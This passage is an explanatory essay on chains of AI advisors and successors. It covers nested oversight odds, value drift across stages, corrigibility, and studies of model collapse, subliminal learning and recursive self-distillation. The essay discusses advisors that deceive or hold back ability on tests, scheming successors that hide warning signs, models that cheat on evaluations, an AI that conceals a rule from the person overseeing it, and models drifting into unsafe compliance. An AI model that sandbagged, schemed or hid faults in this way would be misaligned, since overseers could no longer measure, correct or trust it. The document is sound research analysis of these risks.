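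The percentages come from lines fitted to the results of simplified games. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and a model that deceived for its own reasons might behave differently. In Wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. Chatbot Arena partly measures how much people like a model's answers, rather than its intelligence. The games also lacked an advice protocol as strict as ARAD's. The railway engineer who reads only a proof checker's report has a far greater advantage than the overseer in any of these games.

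### Many small steps or a few large ones

Each percentage in the table is the result of a whole chain of contests. Engels and colleagues studied what they call nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For each game, they chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success.

Their model shows when small steps help. Suppose that on both sides, each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Let D be the total gap the chain has to cross and n the number of equal steps. Let b be the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning the rating lead it would have over an opponent of equal general ability. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply:

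P(all n steps succeed) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − b)/400))]ⁿ.

For a total gap of 1,000 points, this gives the following.

| Number of steps | No built-in advantage | Advantage of 400 points | Advantage of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 13% | 72% |
| 6 | Below 0.1% | 25% | 86% |
| 20 | Practically 0 | 8% | 77% |

An overseer who has no advantage over an equally capable system gains nothing from small steps. Each step is close to a coin toss, and a chain that must win 20 in a row will almost certainly fail. If the overseer has a large advantage, dividing the gap into a few steps raises the chance of success from about one in four to more than four in five. Adding more steps after that lowers the chance, because each one can fail.

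Engels and colleagues prove that when the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the total gap in points. That is one step for about every 174 points. In an even contest, a player with a 174-point lead expects to score 73%. If the Hex figures are any guide, a 174-point gap is several times the one in Wyeth's example. In three of their games, the best number of steps rises with the total gap. In Backdoor Code, where ability helps the opponent more than the overseer, two steps are best for a limited range of gaps and one step is best beyond that range.

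In ARAD, the advice protocol would have to provide the built-in advantage. If it guaranteed that no advisor within a certain gap could do harm, the chance of failure from bad advice at each step would be close to zero, and the principal could take as many small steps as she had time for. The Elo formula never gives a chance of exactly zero, so it describes a protocol that usually works rather than one that always does. It also treats the steps as independent, which is doubtful if each successor learns from the last.

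### Aiming for a gap and overshooting it

An advisor that is too weak only wastes time, but if it is too strong, it may deceive the principal before anyone realises how capable it is. A developer should therefore aim for a gap smaller than the largest she believes is safe, with a margin at least as large as the possible error in her measurements.

This margin can take up most of the safe gap. Suppose the largest safe gap is 170 points and developers can measure an advisor's ability to within 100 points. They should then aim for a gap of 70, and would need about 15 stages instead of six to advance 1,000 points. From the second stage onwards, developers also have to measure the principal, because it is a new model too. If each measurement could be wrong by 100 points, independently of the other, the measured gap could be wrong by about 140. The target then falls to 30 points and the number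 of stages rises above 30. If each stage carries even a small risk of its own, a chain this long may be more dangerous than a shorter one with larger gaps.

An advisor's skill at a particular task may also rise suddenly. Engels and colleagues describe a pattern in which a model may be useless at a game until its general ability passes a threshold, after which a small further increase can make it much better at the game. A developer who found that one advisor could not discover security flaws therefore could not assume that a slightly better advisor would also be harmless.

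In his exchange with Wyeth, Byrnes also argued that if an advisor keeps learning while it works, nobody can find out how good it will be at computer security until it has studied the subject for a long time. Even then, it might have new ideas while advising the principal. Developers could restart it from the same saved copy for every question, so that the principal always consulted the system they had tested. But then it could not build up an understanding of her problem over several weeks, which may be what she needs most.

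### Uneven abilities and withheld effort

A single rating can hide large gaps in the abilities that matter most. A judge might take advice from a language model that matched her in general reasoning, knew much less about courts and was far better at persuasion. Their average ratings would be nearly equal, but the model might be rated several hundred points higher in persuasion, the skill most useful for misleading her.

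After the first chess game, Aphyer suggested that if AI systems become superhuman gradually, social deception may be one of the last areas where they surpass people, because humans seem specialised for it. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues are evidence against this, at least for persuasion by text, but they do not refute it, because persuading a stranger about a policy is easier than keeping up a deception against a suspicious opponent. A developer who used a current language model as the first advisor would probably already have exceeded the limit in persuasion, even if the model lagged behind the principal elsewhere. The limit therefore has to apply separately to each dangerous skill, such as persuasion, concealment and finding flaws in software.

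The principal cannot rely on her own impression of how capable an advisor is. One chess player proposed an easy way to study this, in which a player would receive suggestions from two engines of known strength and try to tell which was stronger. She might more easily distinguish an 1800-rated engine from a 2100-rated one than a 2700 from a 3300, even though the second gap is twice as large. She might also side with the weaker engine because it agreed with her more often. If all advisors far above the principal's level seemed equally capable to her, she could not tell when one was more capable than intended.

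Formal tests avoid this problem, but they only show what an advisor did, and it may be able to do more. A high chess rating is hard to fake, but players can lose on purpose, so a low rating is weak evidence about players who have a reason to hide their strength. A hostile advisor would have such a reason, because the principal would allow it more freedom if she thought it was weak. She needs an upper limit on its ability, but its test score gives only a lower limit.

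Wyeth and Demski expected ordinary training to discourage an advisor from holding back proofs, since withholding them would lower its score. Developers could also train the advisor on the test tasks until its score stopped rising. This would bring out some hidden ability, but it might also teach the advisor new skills and widen the gap they were trying to measure. The advisor might also do its best on the test tasks while hiding a skill that none of them required.

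An advisor's ability is hard to measure even when the advisor isn't deliberately hiding it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, expresses a system's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at between 11.3 hours and more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A principal might be able to check 11.3 hours of work, about a day and a half, line by line, but she would need a very different protocol for 270 hours, which is nearly seven working weeks.

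Neither way of scoring is obviously right. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it may have been able to do it honestly. For ARAD, the cautious choice is to assume the higher figure, but an advisor chosen by that standard might be too weak to help.

### Why a limit on running time is not enough

Developers could limit an advisor's time instead of testing what it can do. In the second of Wyeth and Demski's gambles, the principal can use the advisor's answers because she is confident that it cannot reverse a certain function. The obvious way to justify her confidence is to give the advisor too little time to reverse it. Wyeth later doubted ARAD because of a flaw in this idea.

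Suppose she picks one of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) numbers with 40 binary digits, keeps it secret, and publishes the result of applying a one-way function to it. An advisor that tries a million numbers a second needs up to 13 days to find the secret. If she gives it one second, its chance of success is about one in a million. But if someone had already applied the function to every possible number and stored the numbers in a table sorted by result, the advisor could find the secret in almost no time, with about 40 look-ups. The table would take up several terabytes.

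Language models do something similar in a less orderly way during pretraining, the long first phase of training on an enormous body of text. In the essay *Paradigms for computation*, Wyeth describes pretraining as learning how to learn. It enables a model to pick up a new task from a short description. Most of the computation behind a model's answer happens during training, and only a small part happens after someone asks the question.

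This is why his comparison with a faster person does not apply to language models. A person as intelligent as Wyeth has had about as many years to learn as he has, so limiting that person's extra thinking time would limit nearly all of their advantage. A language model might think for only a second and still draw on more reading than a person could do in thousands of years.

It is hard to say how much ability a given amount of pretraining produces. According to *Paradigms for computation*, there seems to be no well-developed theory of systems that learn in advance in order to learn quickly later. Wyeth thinks a trained network resembles a huge electronic circuit more than the short, general programs that computer scientists traditionally study. For any problem with inputs of a fixed length, some circuit solves it, because a large enough circuit could store every answer. Real networks are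 far too small to store every answer, but mathematicians know very little about what small circuits can't do. Wyeth suspects that some compact circuits do remarkable things for reasons that people may not understand for hundreds of years. If so, developers could know a network's exact size and running time and still have no useful upper limit on its ability.

When the principal designs a puzzle herself, she can defeat stored tables as cryptographers do, by mixing a fresh random number into each calculation or using numbers so long that no table could hold the results. She could also count all the computation used in training as part of the advisor's thinking time, and choose a function that would resist even that much computation. But most advice is not a puzzle of this kind. If pretraining has taught an advisor general methods for finding a weakness in an argument or a person, those methods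 will also work on cases it has never seen. And if she assumes it has thought about everything for thousands of years, she will have to treat almost any unproved advice as a possible trap.

Wyeth says that solving the problem properly would require a very strong theory of how learning in advance produces ability during use. He is somewhat more hopeful about proving things about how pretraining produces good networks than about understanding any particular network afterwards. One commenter thought he was too pessimistic about understanding particular networks, and attributed part of the difficulty to the immaturity of complexity theory.

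Limits on what the advisor may send do not have this weakness. A hundred yes-or-no answers carry the same amount of information however much computation produced them. The doubt therefore matters least for ARAD's most restricted form and most for the later stages, where Wyeth and Demski hoped to relax those limits because the advisor was only slightly smarter than the principal.

### What small steps cost

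Developers who build a chain in small steps have to compete with developers who take large ones. Most of the work in a stage takes just as long when the step is smaller, so halving the gap at each stage nearly doubles the total work needed to reach the same level of intelligence.

Wyeth conceded that the alignment tax would be fairly high, but said it was much smaller than the disadvantage of competing against modern machine learning with a home-made design. A chain can use the same training methods as its competitors, so it benefits whenever those methods improve.

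This is a fair answer if the chain is short or competitors are not improving. If they are improving, the tax grows with time. Suppose rival systems double the length of task they can complete every four months. A chain whose stages each double that length would have to finish a stage every four months to keep pace. If each stage took a year, then after three years the rivals' task length would have grown by a factor of 512 and the chain's by a factor of 8.

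Its developers would then be tempted to widen the gap, shorten the tests or let the advisor say more. Each of these changes would speed up the chain but weaken one of the conditions meant to make it safe. Uncertain measurements make the temptation worse, because a developer under pressure can point to the lower estimate of an advisor's ability.

The size of the tax also depends on what the chain is for. A developer who wanted to keep up with the most capable systems indefinitely would need every stage to be fast. But a developer who wanted two or three stages of help with alignment research could go more slowly, as long as the research was finished before someone else built a system that made it irrelevant. An agreement to slow down the most dangerous kinds of development would help both developers and give researchers time to work out how large a gap is safe.

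## Whether errors fade or build up from stage to stage

Even if every advisor stays within the safe gap, no successor will copy its predecessor and the advisor perfectly. A successor might be slightly too trusting, for example, and pass that fault on to its own successor. Whether the chain ends well depends on whether such faults fade or build up over later stages, and on what people mean by the end of the chain.

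### Three meanings of a safe limit

Some writers imagine a finite chain that stops once its task is done, so the successors have to stay good only until then. Most of the end points that Wyeth and Demski described are of this kind.

Others mean a fixed point, a state that further stages leave unchanged. HCH is one by definition. A fixed point is stable but may be bad. For example, if everyone who copies a recipe leaves out a little salt, the recipe stops changing once it has no salt.

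The most demanding meaning of a safe limit is growth that never ends and stays good throughout. The nested limit of ARAD is an example, since there is always a smarter advisor to consult. Because ability keeps growing, the claim can only be that the principal's values settle. Defending it requires showing that the total risk over infinitely many stages stays small. A chain that is reliable for ten stages might still be almost certain to fail if it continues forever.

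### Two simple models

Two models with invented numbers illustrate the difference. In the first, every stage has a 3% chance of ruining the chain, independently of the others. The chance that a chain of n stages survives is then 0.97ⁿ, which is 74% for ten stages and 22% for fifty. With any constant risk per stage, however small, the chance of survival falls towards zero as n grows.

An endless chain could survive if the risk of failure fell quickly enough from stage to stage. If the first stage had a 3% risk and each later stage had half the risk of the last, about 94% of chains would survive however long they ran. This would require successors to keep getting better at preventing failure, even though each one oversees something more capable.

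Guarantees for a single imitation can also weaken along a chain. With the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, a fatal error might be up to 148 times as likely as with the demonstrator. If the next successor imitated that imitator under the same guarantee, the factor could reach 148², or about 22,000.

The second model describes gradual drift. Let eₙ measure how far the principal at stage n has moved from the first human's values, in arbitrary units. Then

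eₙ₊₁ = r eₙ + d,

where d is the new error that each stage adds and r is the factor by which it multiplies the old error. With r = 0.8, each stage removes a fifth of the error it inherits. With r = 1.1, it makes that error a tenth larger. The table starts from no error and uses d = 1.

| Stages | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 57.3 |
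| 50 | 5.0 | 50 | 1,164 |

When r is below 1, the error settles at d/(1 − r), which here is 5. A principal whose values have drifted by 5 could still be dangerous. When r is above 1, the error grows without bound.

After three stages the columns are close together, so developers who could measure drift only roughly would struggle to tell whether they could safely continue a chain or should stop it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a related result about AI agents that modify themselves to perform better. It constructs two cases with the same first agent, tests and first successor. Later changes can still improve the agent in one case but make no difference in the other. The theorem is about performance, but the same difficulty applies to values, because success at the first stage is only weak evidence of success at the tenth.

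The value of r can also change along the chain. If it were 0.8 for ten stages and 1.1 for the next ten, the error would rise from 4.5 to about 27.5 over the second ten. So anyone who expects an endless chain to stay good has to believe that r stays below 1 as the principals become more capable.

### Agents that want people to correct them

Christiano's main reason to expect errors to shrink is that corrigibility may have a *basin of attraction*, meaning that an agent that starts out mostly corrigible would become more so. Such an agent wants its user to be able to correct its flaws, including flaws in its corrigibility.

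Suppose the director of a food charity uses an AI to manage deliveries. It is supposed to tell her about problems, but it mentions only those it considers serious. When she learns of a spoiled delivery that it didn't report, she asks why. An AI that wants her to stay in control explains its rule. She asks for more detail in future, and the AI trains its successor to follow the new rule, which makes the error smaller. An AI that simply wanted cheap deliveries would have a reason to hide its rule, because her correction might make deliveries more expensive.

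Under this argument, the charity's AI doesn't need perfect values. It can be wrong about many things as long as it helps the director find out. But even a willing AI cannot report a fault it doesn't know it has, so the director has to notice that something is wrong. In the example, she noticed only because news of the spoiled delivery reached her.

The basin also has an edge, beyond which errors grow. An AI that wants the director to feel well informed may behave almost exactly like one that wants her to be well informed, until it finds that reassuring her is easier than informing her. In the drift model, suppose that r is 0.8 while the error is below 6 and 1.1 above that. A chain that starts with no error settles at 5. If one bad stage then adds an extra 2, the error reaches 7 and grows from then on. A chain in a narrow basin might therefore withstand ordinary errors but still fail after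 one accident.

### A chain of simulated researchers

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes a chain in which the successors do the checking. Developers train an AI to imitate a top human researcher working for three months. That AI builds one that imitates the researcher working for six months, which builds a one-year version, and so on. Seven doublings would reach 32 years of work, and twelve would reach more than a thousand.

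Each imitator only has to judge systems similar to itself. Clymer thinks ten copies with three months each could tell whether the six-month version was as competent as a person who had worked for six months. He argues that if each change is small, the main danger is a deceptively aligned successor, which behaves well only under inspection.

Clymer accepted that errors might build up if nobody was looking for them, but argued that a faithful copy of a careful researcher should be looking. The copies could also build a varied group of successors that tended to fail in different ways and could notice one another's faults. He said he did not know whether the copies would succeed.

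The plan gradually gives up control. The six-month version can restrict the one-year version during short tasks, but must then rely on it to build the two-year version. By the end, people are relying on systems that could easily defeat them, and their safety depends on every version in the chain having been trustworthy.

Critics asked what developers should do if they caught an early imitator scheming. Training it to stop showing the signs might only teach it to hide them. One participant suggested that developers use the signs only to reject models, and train a replacement for each rejected model with a different method. This puts less pressure on models to hide their scheming, but it works only if some of the methods produce honest models. Suppose a test catches nine schemers in ten and never flags an honest model. If half of all training attempts produce schemers, about 9% of the models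 that pass will be schemers. If 99% of attempts do, about 91% will be.

Another critic doubted that ten copies could replace one person's longer effort, since some work must be done in order. Clymer conceded that his method was probably very inefficient and said he had used it mainly to show how safety could pass along a chain. In practice, he expected people to train the first systems largely on problems with checkable answers and later systems to find better methods. The critic replied that judgments about whether a successor is trustworthy don't have checkable answers, so good results on the training problems would be weak evidence that a system could make those judgments.

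### Shared blind spots and weaker checks

Varied checkers help most when their mistakes are independent. If each of ten checkers has a 30% chance of missing a flaw, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if 5% of flaws are of a kind that none of them looks for, at least 5% will get through, even with a hundred such checkers. Copies of one researcher are especially likely to share such blind spots.

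A blind spot can also spread from one stage to the next. If a principal underestimates the effect of charm, it will tend to approve charming successors, which will then judge the next generation and have little reason to see charm as a danger.

The value of r depends on the balance between skill at finding flaws and skill at hiding them, though the drift model treats it as a property of the chain. Both skills may improve at every stage. In one of the games that Engels and colleagues studied, greater ability helped the side hiding a flaw more than the side looking for it. If that is the usual pattern, r will rise as the chain goes on. Armstrong's objection, that a model may behave well only because it is weak, is another reason to expect r to rise.

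*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how correction can fail without deception. An agent that can alter how it learns, or which changes to itself it accepts, may keep performing well while becoming harder to correct. The charity's AI might stop adjusting to complaints because its delivery times are already excellent. The problem would not show in its deliveries until the director needed it to change, so developers would have to test how it responds to correction as well as how it performs.

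### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

A chess novice can't say which move a grandmaster will make, but she can expect it to be good. *Vingean reflection*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is this kind of reasoning about an agent whose choices are too hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued in 2013 that a theory of trust between an agent and its successor must allow for such reasoning. An agent would gain little by building a successor whose every action it could predict.

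The early theories based this trust on proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent has to be sure that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets in the way. If □P means "the system can prove P", Löb's theorem states that

if the system proves (□P → P), then it also proves P.

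A system that could prove that its own proofs are reliable in general would prove every statement, including false ones. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent can trust a successor that reasons from weaker assumptions, but each later successor needs weaker assumptions than the one before. After enough generations, the assumptions are too weak to be useful.

The obstacle does not affect the railway successor's proof that a faster checker accepts only valid proofs, because that proof is about whether a program follows the rules of logic. But the successor could not use those rules to prove that everything provable from them is true.

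In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI took a different approach called *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It sets these probabilities like prices in a betting market, so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that uses this method learns to trust its later beliefs as better informed than its current ones.

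Logical induction gives only long-run guarantees, however, and the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. It also describes beliefs, whereas a successor has to make decisions. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) mentions a colleague's proof about decisions. It shows that an agent based on logical induction comes to expect its later actions to do at least as well as any alternative sequence it could compute efficiently, but only for a limited number of steps ahead.

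Demski has stopped trying to get around the Löbian obstacle. He thinks it is better to show that a whole system is probably safe than to demand a proof for each action. In *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a property *tiles* if an agent that has it has no motive to change it in its later self. The usual ways of making decisions fail this test. Imagine that a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails it gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

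0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars

on average. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying is a pure loss, so most agents would refuse. If they could rewrite themselves before the toss, they would become agents that pay.

Demski and colleagues therefore use *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies its later choices. The agent only has to know that it will make those choices by the same rule, not predict what they will be.

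They call the results sketches, and the assumptions are strong. Each modification can change only one decision and must always succeed. The agent's outcomes must depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. The agent must also know how good its best later action will be without knowing which action that is, like a chess player who knows how strong their next move will be before finding it. The theorem also does not rule out a modification that the agent considers exactly as good as making no change.

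Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper that takes an incremental step by allowing any action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. He is now working on trust between two different reasoners. On his page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he describes two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, and asks when one should trust the other. This is closer to the position of ARAD's first principal, who must decide whether to rely on something that reasons differently from her.

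For a chain of advisors, results like these could show that a principal with good values would want its successor to share them, but they don't show whether training will produce that successor. In the drift model, a principal that wants to preserve its values has no reason to cause drift on purpose, yet distillation still adds the error d at every stage. A principal whose values had already gone wrong would also want to preserve those values.

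### Choosing a successor without searching too hard

Demski had earlier proposed a chain that uses *quantilisers* to limit how hard each stage searches for a better successor. A quantiliser ranks the options that some trusted source would produce and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth. If one in a million of the source's options is disastrous, the quantiliser has at most a one in 100,000 chance of picking a disastrous one. A search for the single best option has no such limit, because a disastrous option may have the highest score.

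A *recursive quantiliser* chooses among AI systems that answer questions. One existing system proposes a safe range of new systems, another decides how to score them, and the quantiliser picks from those that score best. People can therefore give feedback on how the systems judge answers as well as on the answers. One reviewer doubted that people could do this well at many levels, since they often miss things in the abstract that would be obvious in a particular case.

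Every round of selection adds some risk. To limit the total, Demski suggested making each new system a small random change to one that people already trust. The new system should be better in every important respect and much less likely to cause a catastrophe, perhaps half as likely. If the process finds no such system, it stops. If the first stage carried a 1% risk and each later stage halved it, the total would stay below 2% however many stages there were.

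These figures depend on each system's own estimate of the risk, and Demski warned that a single bad estimate could lead to catastrophe. A small change is also hard to define. Two systems might give the same answer to every question except how to design the next system, and that difference could ruin all the later stages. He had not worked out in detail how the risks would add up. His rule for stopping is still useful for other chains, because developers who must show an improvement in safety before each new stage are less likely to continue out of habit.

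### Models that learn from other models

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that models can degenerate when each generation learns from text written by the previous one, an effect known as *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear first. If something happens 1% of the time, a sample of 100 examples has about a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model that learns only from that sample may never produce it. Eventually the models write nonsense. For a chain of principals, the early losses are more worrying than the nonsense, because a principal's rare refusals could be among them.

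Later work made the result look less alarming. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that models avoided collapse if developers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data adds one unit of error in every generation. If all the data is kept, the first generation adds one unit, the second a quarter and the third a ninth, and the total stays below 1.65. Developers of a chain could likewise include the first human's record in every successor's training. Later principals could learn from it how she behaved, but not how to handle decisions she never faced.

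Errors can also pass through data that looks harmless. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. For example, a teacher model told to love cats writes only lists of numbers. The researchers remove anything that isn't a number and train a student model on the rest, and the student may then name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that this generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model or very similar ones.

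This condition matters for ARAD because the successor learns from a record that includes the advisor's work. The principal can delete a proof unread, but the successor has to learn to find such proofs, so its training data may contain them. If the advisor and the successor shared a base model, a trait could pass from one to the other without any person or checker seeing it. Starting them from different base models would be a sensible precaution, but it would not help with traits that pass from a principal to its own successor if those two share a base model.

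The effect may be easier to avoid than it first appeared. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the rest fixed. Transmission was strongest when that set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. In one test, a student that had picked up a preference for wolves named the wolf 50% of the time when its instructions matched those used in training. With no instructions, it did so 13% of the time, against about 9% before training. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with small models and simple preferences, so their results do not rule out a dangerous trait passing this way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the signal for one trait can carry over to related traits, so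 a check for the teacher's exact fault might miss what the student had learned.

The most direct evidence that errors build up comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026). In the version with the strongest effect, a model answered requests with a short cue attached, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and then learned to give the same answers without the cue. The updated model supplied the answers for the next round. The researchers used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely.

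With the cue "Excellent", a version of the model Qwen3 complied with 97% of 440 other unsafe requests, up from 31%. Another model, Phi-4, went from 26% to 94%. Both remained as good at mathematics and at following instructions, so a developer who tested only ability would not have noticed the change. Compliance also rose, to as much as 64%, when the cue was feedback from a simulated user who praised the refusals.

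Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the change. The effect was stronger in larger models, which counts against the hope that more capable successors will automatically be better at preserving what they inherit.

The cue "Do not help with my request" did not make the models less safe. Specially selected harmless requests caused drift, but randomly chosen ones did not. The researchers reported results for each model at roughly its most misaligned point, and nobody checked the models between rounds. Christiano and Clymer both rely on such checks, so the experiment shows how fast an uncorrected chain can go wrong, but it didn't test whether correction would work.

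*SAHOO* (2026) proposes correcting errors by measuring drift after each round and blocking changes whose drift exceeds a threshold learned from examples. The threshold may be wrong for later models that differ greatly from those examples. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, automated researchers corrected known alignment failures. This result is more encouraging, but a successor would also have to find faults that nobody had thought to test for. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether alignment survives a long series of updates.

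### When people could hand over the work

At some point in a long chain, people would stop checking and leave the rest to the successors. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers when this would be reasonable. Deferring here means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with other dangers and making strategic decisions. The essay calls this hugely risky, especially in a hurry, and says it would be much better to have more time for safety work.

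It extends Christiano's argument to a "Basin of Good Deference". Systems in this basin would make their successors more aligned, wiser and more competent at managing the situation, so the first ones would not have to be perfect. Willingness to accept correction would not be enough, because a system that always obeyed the charity's director but had poor judgement could build a dangerous successor with her full approval.

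The systems must not be scheming, must stay corrigible to some group of people or a human-run institution, and must have good judgement on open-ended questions where nobody can check the answer. They have to keep this up through the equivalent of decades of human work, while they reflect on their situation and influence one another's ideas. Redwood Research guesses that most of the difficulty lies in matching top human experts safely for about a month, and that going from there to a decade would be easier. Clymer's plan also relies on this, since how long each version after the first can work depends on the one before.

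The essay recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because they are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. They might work more than 30 times as fast as a person, so there would be little need for more intelligent ones at the start. They could then spend a long time deciding whether to build anything smarter. People would have to get only a short chain right, and the AI systems that succeed them would take on the question of an endless one.

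Redwood Research puts the chance that the systems would manage the risks, given a good start, at perhaps more than 90%, even with only about a month's lead over other dangers. This is a rough personal judgement, and Redwood mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming, which it considers a large part of the problem. It is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but less sure how hard it would be to reach. Without such a basin, people could still use AI systems for other work but would have to build trustworthy successors themselves.

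Staying in the basin also takes effort. According to the essay, the research needed to keep successors trustworthy might be negligible compared with the research needed to make them more capable, or it might be ten times as much. Suppose each increase in ability takes a month of research and making it safe takes another ten. Developers with a three-month lead would lose it before completing even one stage safely, unless they gained more time, for example by persuading their rivals to slow down. In the drift model, r therefore depends partly on what developers choose to do. Careful developers might keep it below 1 by spending longer on each stage, but let it rise above 1 if they were afraid of losing their lead.

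## Who the principals should be, and why there should be several

Even a chain that added no errors would preserve its first principal's faults. Wyeth and Demski wanted that principal to be careful, clever, wise and good, and hoped that running the process with many such people would make up for mistakes in choosing them. Critics doubt that anyone can recognise such a person, and disagree about whether several would be safer than one.

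### What a principal has to be like

A harbour master wants to adopt a new plan for berthing ships, and asks her advisor to prove that it keeps every tanker a safe distance from the ferries. A storm is two hours away. The advisor has proved the plan safe for every berth but one, and offers to explain in plain English why the last berth is safe too. If she is careful, she rejects the explanation because she can't check it, and leaves one tanker outside the harbour. The storm may damage that tanker, and she will never be able to show its owners that she was right.

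By wisdom, Wyeth means knowing the protocol and its mathematics as second nature. It matters when something happens that the rules don't mention. If the proof checker crashed halfway through, a principal who had only memorised the rules might restart it with a simpler statement. A principal who understood why the statements had to be fixed in advance would see that changing one now would let the advisor steer her.

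She also has to be wary of her own ideas. Wyeth and Demski point out that people search through many ideas for the ones that seem most convincing, and that this search can exploit their own biases. The harbour master might think of twenty reasons to listen to the explanation and remember only the best one.

Later principals, which are copies, may spend what feels like years with little company, dealing mostly with advisors that could be hostile. Wyeth wrote that the first principal should ideally be a "steely-eyed missile man", NASA slang for an engineer who stays calm in an emergency. But someone who can stay calm for a few hours may not be stable through years of isolation.

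Some of these qualities conflict. If a sailor on the waiting tanker has a heart attack, a good person will badly want to use the unproved berth. An advisor that knew her well could withhold proofs in just the cases where refusing would hurt somebody. The developers therefore need a person who cares a great deal about others but will let one of them come to harm rather than break a rule. Such people are rare and can be hard to distinguish from people who simply care less.

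### Whether anyone can test for these qualities

Chris Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares ways to build AI systems that give wise advice. This raises the same difficulty as choosing human principals, which Leong does not discuss. People disagree about what wisdom is, and they can usually confirm that someone has it only by watching that person in many kinds of situations over a long time. An AI trained to give advice that its raters consider wise may learn to flatter them.

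Leong therefore prefers to imitate particular people whom the developers consider wise. Checking whether a person would say something is much easier than checking whether it is wise. The developers can ask the person, or hold back some of her writing and test how well the model predicts it. They can also ask her the questions on which the model's predictions are least certain, or ask her to reconsider views that seem to contradict each other. Leong calls his assessments "hot-takes" and reports no experiments.

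These checks would help show whether the first successor resembles its principal, but not whether the principal was a good choice. They also become weaker further along the chain, because nobody can ask the harbour master what she would say after another fifty years of thought and a dozen advisors.

Leong adds that choosing a person to imitate means choosing how that person reasons in unfamiliar situations and how they decide whether a situation is unfamiliar. Developers could test how well candidates recognize unfamiliar situations before choosing anyone. They might give each candidate a hundred routine problems, alter ten so that the usual method no longer works, and count how many of the ten the candidate notices.

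Testing obedience to the protocol under pressure takes much longer. If a candidate gets through n staged emergencies without breaking a rule, the developers can be 95% confident that she breaks rules in fewer than about 3/n of such cases. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 emergencies, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. No person could sit through 30,000 emergencies, but the developers could test a digital copy that many times by restarting it from the same saved state, though this would be cruel if the copy could suffer.

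The calculation also assumes that real emergencies resemble the staged ones, but a hostile advisor would look for a kind of pressure the developers had not thought of. In the second game of Deception Chess, time pressure and a tempting rook were enough for a lying advisor to succeed.

Developers could test a copy's sanity by running it through years of experience in a few weeks and watching for signs of breakdown before they relied on it. But they could not find out in advance how it would cope with being far more intelligent than any human has been.

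Goodness is the hardest quality to test. Many people behave well partly because others can stop them, and a person who would abuse total power may never have had the chance. In a discussion of a related scheme, one critic accepted that a single cautious, wise and saintly principal would probably be safe as long as power did not corrupt her, but asked which current head of state or AI company leader the scheme's defender had in mind. The defender replied that finding a trustworthy person was very hard, but at least it was a familiar human problem. People have usually managed that problem by limiting how much power anyone holds and for how long, rather than by picking the right person.

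### Whether good values survive strange conditions

Wei Dai doubts that even an excellent candidate would stay safe. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike those in their training, and on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. Dai sees no reason why human values should be more reliable. He used to assume that people go wrong in rare cases, as software does, but he came to think that they probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly in many of the situations outside it.

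An AI could push someone out of that region while sincerely trying to help her. It might give her power faster than her moral development could keep up, or offer her something far more addictive than any video game. If it searched for what she would like best, it would in effect be searching for the things she is most wrong about. If she asked for a moral argument, it might produce one that was extremely persuasive but false. An advice protocol can block such an argument, but it does much less to stop her from gaining power too quickly. Even if every proof the harbour master receives is valid, nothing in her life has prepared her for what happens if the results make her the richest person in the world.

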